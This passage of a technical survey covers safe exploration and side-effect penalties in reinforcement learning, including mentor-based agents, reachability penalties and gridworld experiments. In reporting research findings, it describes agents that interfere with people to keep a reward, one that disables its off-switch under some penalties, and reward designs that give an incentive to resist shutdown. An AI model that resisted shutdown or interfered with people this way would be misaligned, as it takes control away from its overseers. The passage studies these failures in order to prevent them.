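How the teacher rescues the student also affects how well the student learns. In a grid world with dangerous lakes, some students were moved back one step when rescued. They reached the goal without failures in training, but their progress stalled because they had learned to recover from mistakes in a way that the real environment does not allow. Students who were sent back to the start rarely got far enough to find the goal. The best sequence, which the teacher found by training 30 students, moved students back one step at first and sent them back to the start later in training.

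In a simulated moon landing, students with such a sequence crashed 1.6 times on average during training, compared with 1,229 times for students without a teacher. After training, the two groups landed successfully about equally often, in 88% and 90% of attempts, so the teacher's students still failed about one landing in ten once they were on their own. The builder also has to supply rescues that work, which requires some local knowledge of the dynamics.

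An agent can also call for rescue itself, so that nobody has to watch. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, observe that earlier safe-learning methods assumed a safety label for every state the agent visits. Their method, PAINT, needs far fewer labels because irreversibility has a simple structure in time. Once the agent is stuck, every later state is stuck too, and if a state is reversible, so was every state before it. The method works as follows:

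1. The agent acts until a classifier gives its present state less than a 50% chance of being reversible. It then asks a person for a reset.
2. The person labels the middle state of the record since the last reset. If that state is reversible, the agent got stuck later, and otherwise it got stuck earlier. Halving the record repeatedly finds the first irreversible state, which takes about 17 labels for 100,000 steps.
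3. The classifier trains on all the labels. In the agent's learning, every action that leads to an irreversible state gets a value lower than any the task could give.

| Simulated task | Labels used | Resets requested |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with trenches | 3,260 for 200,000 states | (fixed schedule) |
| Moving a mug on a table | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running cheetah that can flip over | 8,748 for 3 million states | about 750 |

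In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed roughly one reset per 25,000 steps, far fewer than Eysenbach and colleagues' method. On the cheetah task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version that received a label at every step. The agent also learned faster when it acted at random for a while after predicting that it was stuck, because this gave the classifier examples of more kinds of irreversible state.

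These figures measure how much human work the method saves. PAINT shares the main limit of Eysenbach and colleagues' method, since it cannot prevent the agent's first fall into each kind of trap. If the agent first meets irreversible states late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, and the agent may stay stuck for a long time before it asks for help. In the maze, the classifier labeled everything except the path to the goal irreversible. These labels helped with that task, but a robot given a new destination would have to unlearn them.

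Xie and colleagues prove that a small classifier error can cause only a limited loss of reward, but their bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and an error of at most 0.01 in every state, the bound on the loss is 200, although no policy can earn more than 100.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Critics and classifiers learn about danger from examples. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, examines what happens to an agent that must collect all its examples itself.

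The agent may face any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments with traps and with rules that change over time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, discounted and scaled so that perfect reward forever has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

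$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

where $V^*_\nu$ is the best value any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. Like the guarantees of R-max and E3, this is a lenient standard, which even a robot at the foot of the stairs meets.

The theorem concerns any event $E$, such as the destruction of the agent. $E$ stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause $E$ with at least some probability $\varepsilon$. If the true environment never offers near-perfect reward forever, which the paper calls the "No Heaven" assumption, then with probability 1 either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible. When $E$ is the agent's destruction, this means the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Losing that ability would severely limit a capable agent in the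 real world, which is why the title includes "incapacitated".

The proof first shows that the agent tries everything:

1. Suppose the agent drives down the stairs only $n$ times and then never again, although it keeps passing them.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the true one, except that drive number $n+1$ leads to perfect reward forever. A program can compute this environment, and nothing the agent has seen rules it out.
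3. In the imagined environment, the best possible value is 1 each time the agent passes the stairs. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in that environment.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to drive down the stairs again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt.

If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the chance of survival is below 1% after 500 attempts. A weaker form of optimality, in which the gap to optimal performance only has to vanish on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

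The theorem formally requires the No Heaven assumption, because an agent that already earned near-perfect reward could stop looking for more. But the argument depends mostly on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment. It would not apply to an agent that could dismiss the possibility of a paradise at the bottom of the stairs without testing for it. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tried, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful.

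Agents that plan with a prior belief can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown date, after which it always gives 1. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to this date ever coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the date will ever come below 1%. Another attempt would lower its expected value to at most 0.46, so it stops exploring.

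The theorem shows that guaranteed success in every environment is the wrong goal for an agent that can be destroyed, so a safe explorer needs a different standard. It gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed, so a robot with a working life of ten years might never come to harm.

### Learning from a mentor

In most of this theory, the standard is for the agent to do as well as a mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider blocking the better solution where people can recognise risky actions as they arise. But a mentor can protect the agent from dangers that a person who blocks actions would miss. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent started it. An agent that explores only by letting the mentor act does not start such sequences as experiments.

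The agent Mentee hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. It starts with a limited amount to learn, so the probability that it asks for help goes to zero, and its long-run value is at least the mentor's. In a 10-by-10 grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, because when it acts on its own beliefs, they may still be wrong about a trap.

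*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes those actions cautious too. Its agent plans for the worst case among a set of world-models, as in a robust MDP, and a parameter controls how much of the agent's belief the set must cover. Suppose the robot believes with 90% probability that a dark patch is a rug and with 8% that it is a stairwell. If the set must cover 80% of its belief, it needs only the rug model, and the robot drives on. If the set must cover 95%, it also includes the stairwell model, and the robot has a reason to ask for help.

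Pessimism alone would stop the agent from exploring, so at each step it may defer to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's value is at least the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to zero. More pessimism makes the agent more reluctant to cause anything unprecedented. In a post with the same title as the paper, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent also needs more observations before it acts and is almost certainly less likely to do better than a human. The design is idealised and assumes unlimited computing power.

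*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains explicit rates for a more limited problem. The agent has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behavior in it. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$ in every state. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current belief and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor would never take that action. If so, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.

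The agent's planning horizon is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The total reward it loses compared with the best policy grows like $H^{3/4}$, and the number of steps it delegates grows like $H^{1/4}$. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long therefore multiplies the number of delegated steps by only about ten and reduces the loss per step to a tenth. The agent can do better than its mentor, who might choose almost at random among safe actions. But the bound on the loss also grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and a constant of 1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

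### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A real robot never sees exactly the same state twice, so it cannot collect the mentor's answer for every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, have the agent reuse answers from similar states. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y$ in state $x$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. They assume that

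$$\big|\,\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\,\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Advice borrowed from state $x'$ becomes less reliable in proportion to the distance. The agent's chance of surviving $T$ steps is the product of the $\mu$ values at those steps. The goal is for the gap between the agent's chance and the mentor's to go to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

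Suppose the states lie on an interval of length 1, and the robot asks for help whenever it is more than 0.05 from every state where it has already asked. Otherwise it follows the advice it received at the nearest of those states. Any two states where it asked are more than 0.05 apart, so it asks at most 20 times, however long it runs. If using advice from another state adds at most 0.2 to the failure probability per unit of distance, each step without a question adds at most $0.2 \times 0.05 = 1\%$.

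Over 100 such steps, those small risks could add up to a 63% chance of failure, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To reduce this risk, the robot could use a smaller distance $r$. Keeping the added risk over $T$ steps to at most 5% requires $0.2\,r\,T \le 0.05$, so $r$ can be at most $0.25/T$. At that distance, the limit on its requests for help is $4T$, which is more than the number of steps it takes, so the rule by itself cannot guarantee both safety and independence.

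No other rule can either, unless the mentor's policy has some pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. In their proof, they divide the interval into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, at least 90% of the sections contain no answer, and the agent is wrong there about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only 0.0025% on average to the probability of failure, but there are so many wrong guesses that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 80,000.

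The solution is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Suppose the robot knows that the mentor goes left below some cut-off and right above it, but not where the cut-off is. The robot then needs to ask only when a state falls between the highest "left" answer and the lowest "right" answer. If states are drawn uniformly at random, it asks fewer than 20 times on average in 10,000 steps and never makes a mistake.

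Plaut and colleagues' algorithm handles a much wider range of policies, as long as an ordinary learner could learn to imitate them. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action and learns from occasional questions, which keeps the number of mistakes small. The agent also asks for help whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a nearby state, which limits the harm from each mistake. If the learner makes at most five mistakes and each adds at most 1% risk, the total is at most 5%, whether the robot runs for 100 steps or a million.

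This result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP where mistakes can be permanent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same start, so if a robot falls down the stairs on its first day, the gap between its reward and the mentor's keeps growing every day after. The main idea of the proof is that a harmful departure from the mentor's behaviour can lose at most the reward of all $T$ steps. If $\rho$ bounds the total added harm in the catastrophe problem, the lost reward is at most $(T+1)\rho$, and since $\rho$ shrinks as $T$ grows, the loss per step goes to zero.

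How fast this happens depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, a robot with one-dimensional states would ask on about 3% of them. With ten dimensions, the figure is about 53%, and a camera image has thousands. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. They suggest that a set of recorded data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

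| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen, Catt and Hutter) | The prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy | At least the mentor's value in the long run, with ever rarer questions |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | An idealised Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power | The same, with more reluctance to do anything unprecedented |
| Delegation (Kosoy) | Finite hypotheses, states and actions; a mentor who avoids every trap and is sometimes optimal | Loss per step against the best policy goes to zero |
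| Avoiding catastrophe (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Advice carries over to similar states; a learnable mentor policy | Total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero |
| Irreversible dynamics (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | The same, applied to the transition probabilities | Loss per step against the mentor goes to zero |

All five depend on the mentor. If the mentor occasionally drives past the stairwell too fast, an agent that matches the mentor will too. Kosoy's guarantee no longer holds if the mentor ever enters a trap. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which is easy when a robot can wait in a corridor but much harder when a car has half a second to brake.

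### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. In each round, it sees a situation $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The distance $\|x\|$ measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The agent knows that committing is beneficial at distance 0, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It learns the result only when it commits.

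The first impossibility result concerns agents that explore without considering how unfamiliar the situation is. Suppose extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance $\|x\|$ is infinite, and the reward for committing is $1 - L\|x\|$. An agent that always commits in the first round then has an infinite expected loss from that round alone. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once have this problem, and waiting a fixed number of rounds first does not help.

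The second result shows that a cautious agent may have no safe way to learn whether it should commit. Suppose that all $T$ situations lie at distance $T$. Committing might always give a reward of 1, or it might always give $1 - LT$, and the agent can only find out by trying. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $L = 1$, an agent that never commits gives up 1,000 in the good case, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the bad case. No algorithm can make the average loss per round go to zero in both cases.

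Between these extremes, the agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region around distance 0 and always abstains outside it. Inside the region, it commits unless its evidence already shows that committing is harmful. With $L = 1$, committing at distance 5 loses less than 5, so the radius of the region limits the loss from any single attempt. The radius grows with the number of rounds, because a single large loss affects the average less over a longer run. If the situations come independently from any fixed distribution, the average loss per round goes to zero, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

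The algorithm therefore accepts some harm in exchange for information, and the builder must be able to express that harm as a finite loss. The algorithm also requires abstaining to be harmless everywhere. Stopping is nearly harmless for a robot in an empty corridor, but not for one in a fire exit while people are trying to leave.

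## How penalties for irreversible change make an agent interfere with others

Several of the methods above teach a robot to avoid changes that it cannot undo. People also make irreversible changes, most of them harmless, such as eating lunch, opening packages and throwing things away. A robot rewarded for keeping its starting state reachable loses that reward no matter who makes that state unreachable, so it has an incentive to stop people from making such changes.

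Suppose the builder adds 0.01 to the robot's reward at every step where it could still put the floor back as it was that morning. At step 100 of the 500-step day, a colleague is about to eat a sandwich that has been on the counter since the morning. If she eats it, the robot loses the bonus for the remaining 400 steps, which is worth four parcels. If the robot instead spends ten steps moving the sandwich out of her reach, it keeps the bonus, because it can still put the sandwich back. It loses one delivery by interfering but ends up three parcels better off than if it had let her eat.

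A more capable agent could protect its bonus in more drastic ways. Victoria Krakovna, who led much of the research on this problem, warned on the AI safety podcast AXRP that such an agent may have an incentive to take control of its surroundings to keep them stable.

### The baseline and the deviation measure

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the design of such a penalty into two choices. At every step the agent receives

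$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is the baseline, the state against which the builder measures the agent's effects. The deviation measure $d$ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a strict constraint because some tasks require irreversible actions. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

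They compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

The deviation measures build on reachability. If $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, the reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

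$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches the state.

Unreachability measures only whether the agent can get to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

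Relative reachability considers every state $s$ and averages how much harder each one has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\left(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\right)$$

Attainable utility replaces the states with $n$ reward functions. It averages the change in $V_i$, the most reward the agent could collect under function $i$:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t)\right|$$

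Unreachability is too crude to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking two. A room with two vases has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Once the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$ gives a penalty of 1/2. Breaking the other vase raises the penalty to 3/4. Unreachability gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the other.

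### A dish of sushi

The standard example of interference is set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. A robot has an unrelated task on the other side of the room, but it can take the dish off the belt on the way.

Suppose there are ten equally weighted states, and the dish is uneaten in five of them. At the start, the robot can reach all ten. After the person eats the dish, the robot can no longer reach those five. The table gives the relative reachability penalty for each outcome.

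| Outcome | Against the starting state | Against the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The person eats the dish | 0.5 | 0 |
| The robot takes the dish | about 0 | about 0 |

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the robot is penalized when the person eats the meal. It can avoid this penalty by taking the dish away, since it can put the dish back later. An inaction baseline removes the penalty for the meal, because the person would also have eaten it if the robot had done nothing.

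The inaction baseline removes the robot's reason to interfere, but taking the dish still incurs almost no penalty, so the robot may take it if it is on the shortest route. With a penalty on all differences, including increases in reachability, the penalty for taking the dish would be 0.5.

### What the first experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in small grids, with 20 runs for each. They scaled scores so that 1 represents the best possible behaviour and 0 represents the behaviour each grid tests for.

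In Sushi, the robot can reach its goal equally fast with or without taking the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline, agents using the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 because the penalty made them take the dish. With either inaction baseline, agents using any of the penalties scored close to 1.

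With the unreachability penalty and the starting-state baseline, the robot also left the dish alone, although the general argument predicts interference. The robot cannot restore the starting state in this grid, so it receives the maximum penalty whether or not it interferes. Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid in an interview on the AXRP podcast.

In Vase, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. With the inaction baseline, several penalties made the agent collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own effects to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If breaking it would take three steps, then with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the broken-vase states are about 3% less reachable than in the baseline.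 The agent is penalized for this at every step until the vase breaks. Undiscounted relative reachability avoids this problem because the agent could still break the vase at any time.

The stepwise baseline also prevents offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent pays nothing for leaving it there. But a simple comparison with the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the futures that would follow from both states if the agent then did nothing. Each state's value is a weighted average over that future:

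$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\left(I^k(s)\right)$$

where $I^k(s)$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from $s$, and $V_x$ is either the reachability of state $x$ or the reward attainable under function $x$.

In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. On the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, the box stays movable. Both paths make the starting state unreachable, so the unreachability penalty failed with all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

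| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase | Corners the box |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, starting state | Takes the dish | Keeps the vase | Keeps the box movable |
| Discounted relative reachability, inaction | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back | Keeps the box movable |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase | Keeps the box movable |

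These scores measure the policies after training. Each agent began by acting at random, and its exploration rate fell to zero over 9,000 episodes, so the penalties did not prevent damage while the agents were learning. For each penalty and grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score. A builder without that score could not choose the weight this way. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

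Another grid tested whether the agent would interfere with a person's control over it. An off-switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only decreases. It did not do so under versions that penalised every difference, but these also make it harder for an agent to make changes that people want.

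### A definition of interference

The sushi example shows interference without defining it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, supply a definition. They start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for its ability to complete possible future tasks:

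$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\right]$$

Future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, and $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps needed to complete it from the present state. $D$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that. If the only future task is to return to the starting state, this reward becomes the reward for reversibility.

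The definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as doing nothing, that represents the default course of action. Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero, so that the value of a policy is only the extra reward it collects:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by departing from the default policy $\pi'$, so an interference incentive exists if some policy $\pi$ has $W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

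Their smallest example has two states. Let $x_0$ be "sandwich uneaten" and $x_1$ "sandwich eaten", with no way back. The default leads to $x_1$, and one other action keeps the world in $x_0$. The agent has an interference incentive whenever

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities of future tasks that end in $x_0$ and $x_1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gains by protecting the sandwich as soon as about 1% of future tasks require it. If both tasks are equally likely, protecting it is worth $0.985\beta$ and allowing the meal $0.495\beta$, apart from a first-step reward that both policies collect.

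To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only once both agents could have completed it, so the value of task $i$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max\left(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T)\right)}\right]$$

where $s'_T$ is the reference agent's state. The reference agent let the person eat, so it can never complete a task that needs the sandwich. The real agent therefore earns nothing by saving it.

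For a deterministic environment, the proof takes three steps:

1. The larger of two numbers of steps is at least the reference agent's number, so $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))} \le \gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$ for every task and every time.
2. Adding up over all tasks and times shows that no policy can collect more than the right-hand side of that inequality.
3. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it collects exactly that amount.

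In deterministic environments, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The theorem covers only an agent without a task. Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that the definition does not specify how the penalty should rank policies when the agent has a task, which is when the problem of a dish on the shortest route arises.

### What changes with chance

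The proof fails when the outcome of doing nothing is random. Suppose a person walks through a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the value of a future task that needs the vase is roughly the probability that both the real agent and the reference agent still have an intact one. If the two outcomes are independent, a robot that does nothing gets $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A robot that keeps the person away from the vase gets $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$, so it again has a reason to interfere.

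Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome of the robot's actions with what would have happened given the same random events. In the 10% of cases where the person was going to break the vase, the vase is also broken for the reference agent, so the robot gains nothing by protecting it. In the other 90%, the robot is still penalized if it breaks the vase itself. A simulator can repeat a run with the same random seed, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent in a real corridor.

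### Results with future tasks

The 2020 experiments reused the three grids, with a version of Sushi where taking the dish requires a detour and one of Vase where a vase blocks the shortest path. They also included puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap two or three boxes on the way. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
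|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility bonus failed on the coin puzzles because a collected coin disappears, so the agent loses its whole bonus with the first coin and then has no reason to spare the boxes. The exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle but still trapped about one box per episode. The averages come from the last 1,000 episodes, after exploration had ended, so they describe the final policies.

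### An open door and a rescued vase

The 2018 paper favours the stepwise baseline because it prevents offsetting, but the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline policy from the start because some offsetting is useful.

In the paper's example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 0.5 and the agent loses 0.1 for the time it takes to close the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the 0.5 penalty as soon as it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on would break the vase. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent loses 0.6 in total if it closes the door and 0.5 if it leaves it open. If the baseline instead runs from the start, the vase stays intact in the baseline, so the agent loses 0.5 if it leaves the door open and only 0.1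 if it closes it.

But this baseline also makes the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose fixing this in the task reward. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of only once for moving the vase, it no longer gains by breaking it.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this proposal. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state and give reward along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after its task is complete has a new reason to resist being switched off. They consider offsetting unsolved, and suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the goal, which the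 agent should not undo, from the effects of the steps towards it, which it may undo.

With a baseline that runs from the start, the problem gets worse over time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that reversing an old change can do severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it. On AXRP, Krakovna tentatively suggests resetting the baseline after each subtask, though she calls this ad hoc. A reset at each handover would remove any reason for the delivery robot to take back yesterday's parcels, but a door it had left open would also become part of the new baseline.

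### What counts as doing nothing

The inaction baselines rely on an action that amounts to doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash. With the stepwise baseline, the crash is the default outcome at every moment, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, as Krakovna and colleagues note. Starting the baseline earlier does not always help, because the car may already be moving in the starting state, as it is when the agent described by Lindner and colleagues takes over from a human driver.

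The papers differ on what a baseline is for. In the 2020 paper, it represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and is used to filter out harm that the agent did not cause. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Standing still can be both for a robot in an empty corridor, but a safe baseline for the car would have to be something like "follow the road", which requires knowledge of driving and doesn't carry over to other tasks.

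*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference point, which Kosoy proposed in 2021. It is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human, and it is used to judge how well an agent performs, not to measure side effects. If it were used as a baseline for side effects, the agent would avoid the crash but would have to predict how the human would have driven.

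The assumption of inaction also distorts the forecasts that the stepwise baseline needs. If a robot jumps over a gap, a forecast in which it does nothing afterwards leaves out its landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead.

### Chaotic environments

In some environments, almost any action eventually changes almost everything. A robot that crosses a courtyard disturbs the air, and months later the weather differs from what it would have been. Lindner and colleagues argue that if such differences are penalized, no penalty weight $\beta$ works well. A high $\beta$ stops the robot from moving, and a $\beta$ low enough to let it move may also let it do real harm. Better prediction makes this problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences it causes.

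One reply, from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in 2017, is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Suppose it rains on 30% of days whether or not the robot moves, but movement changes which days are wet. If the histories with and without movement are independent, they differ on 42% of days, but the probability of rain is the same in both. A penalty on changes in probability would therefore let the robot cross the courtyard.

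This reply conflicts with the remedy for chance. In the room with the vase, a robot could stop the person every time and break the vase itself on one day in ten. The probability of a broken vase would remain 10%, so the robot would receive no penalty for either act. Comparing outcomes with the same random events held fixed would penalise both acts, but it would also penalise every change in the weather that the robot caused. Naiff and Goel propose counting only effects that the agent can predict, which excludes most changes in the weather but depends on how good the agent's model is.

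### When people want help

A penalty for departing from inaction also discourages helpful actions that the reward doesn't cover. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a grid based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.01 per step, and earned nothing for sparing vats or rescuing people.

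In one layout, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest path. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to save time, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. It rescued nobody in another layout, where the vat stood to one side. With a side-effect penalty based on stepwise inaction, it freed the person on the shortest path in only 0.3% of episodes. Adding a reward for the trapped person's estimated well-being raised the rescue rate to 99.8% in both layouts.

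The builder could reward rescues, but only after thinking of the vat, and a general penalty is meant to cover what the builder has not thought of. Lindner and colleagues add that the penalty discourages unexpected benefits, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide at a chemical plant.

Inaction has advantages when the agent is unsure whether its help is wanted. Naiff and Goel give the example of an agent that believes a person might commit a crime. They argue that the agent should not restrain the person, because doing so would have a large impact and only a debatable benefit. The delivery robot could similarly be reasonable in leaving alone a person who is blocking its way, but a person trapped under a fallen shelf needs it to act.

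### Larger environments

Computing how reachable each state is from every other is feasible only in small grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper noted that methods such as attainable utility needed more research before they could work with large, changing state spaces.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, which has billions of states. Their agent maximises

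$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\left|Q_1(s,a) - Q_1(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

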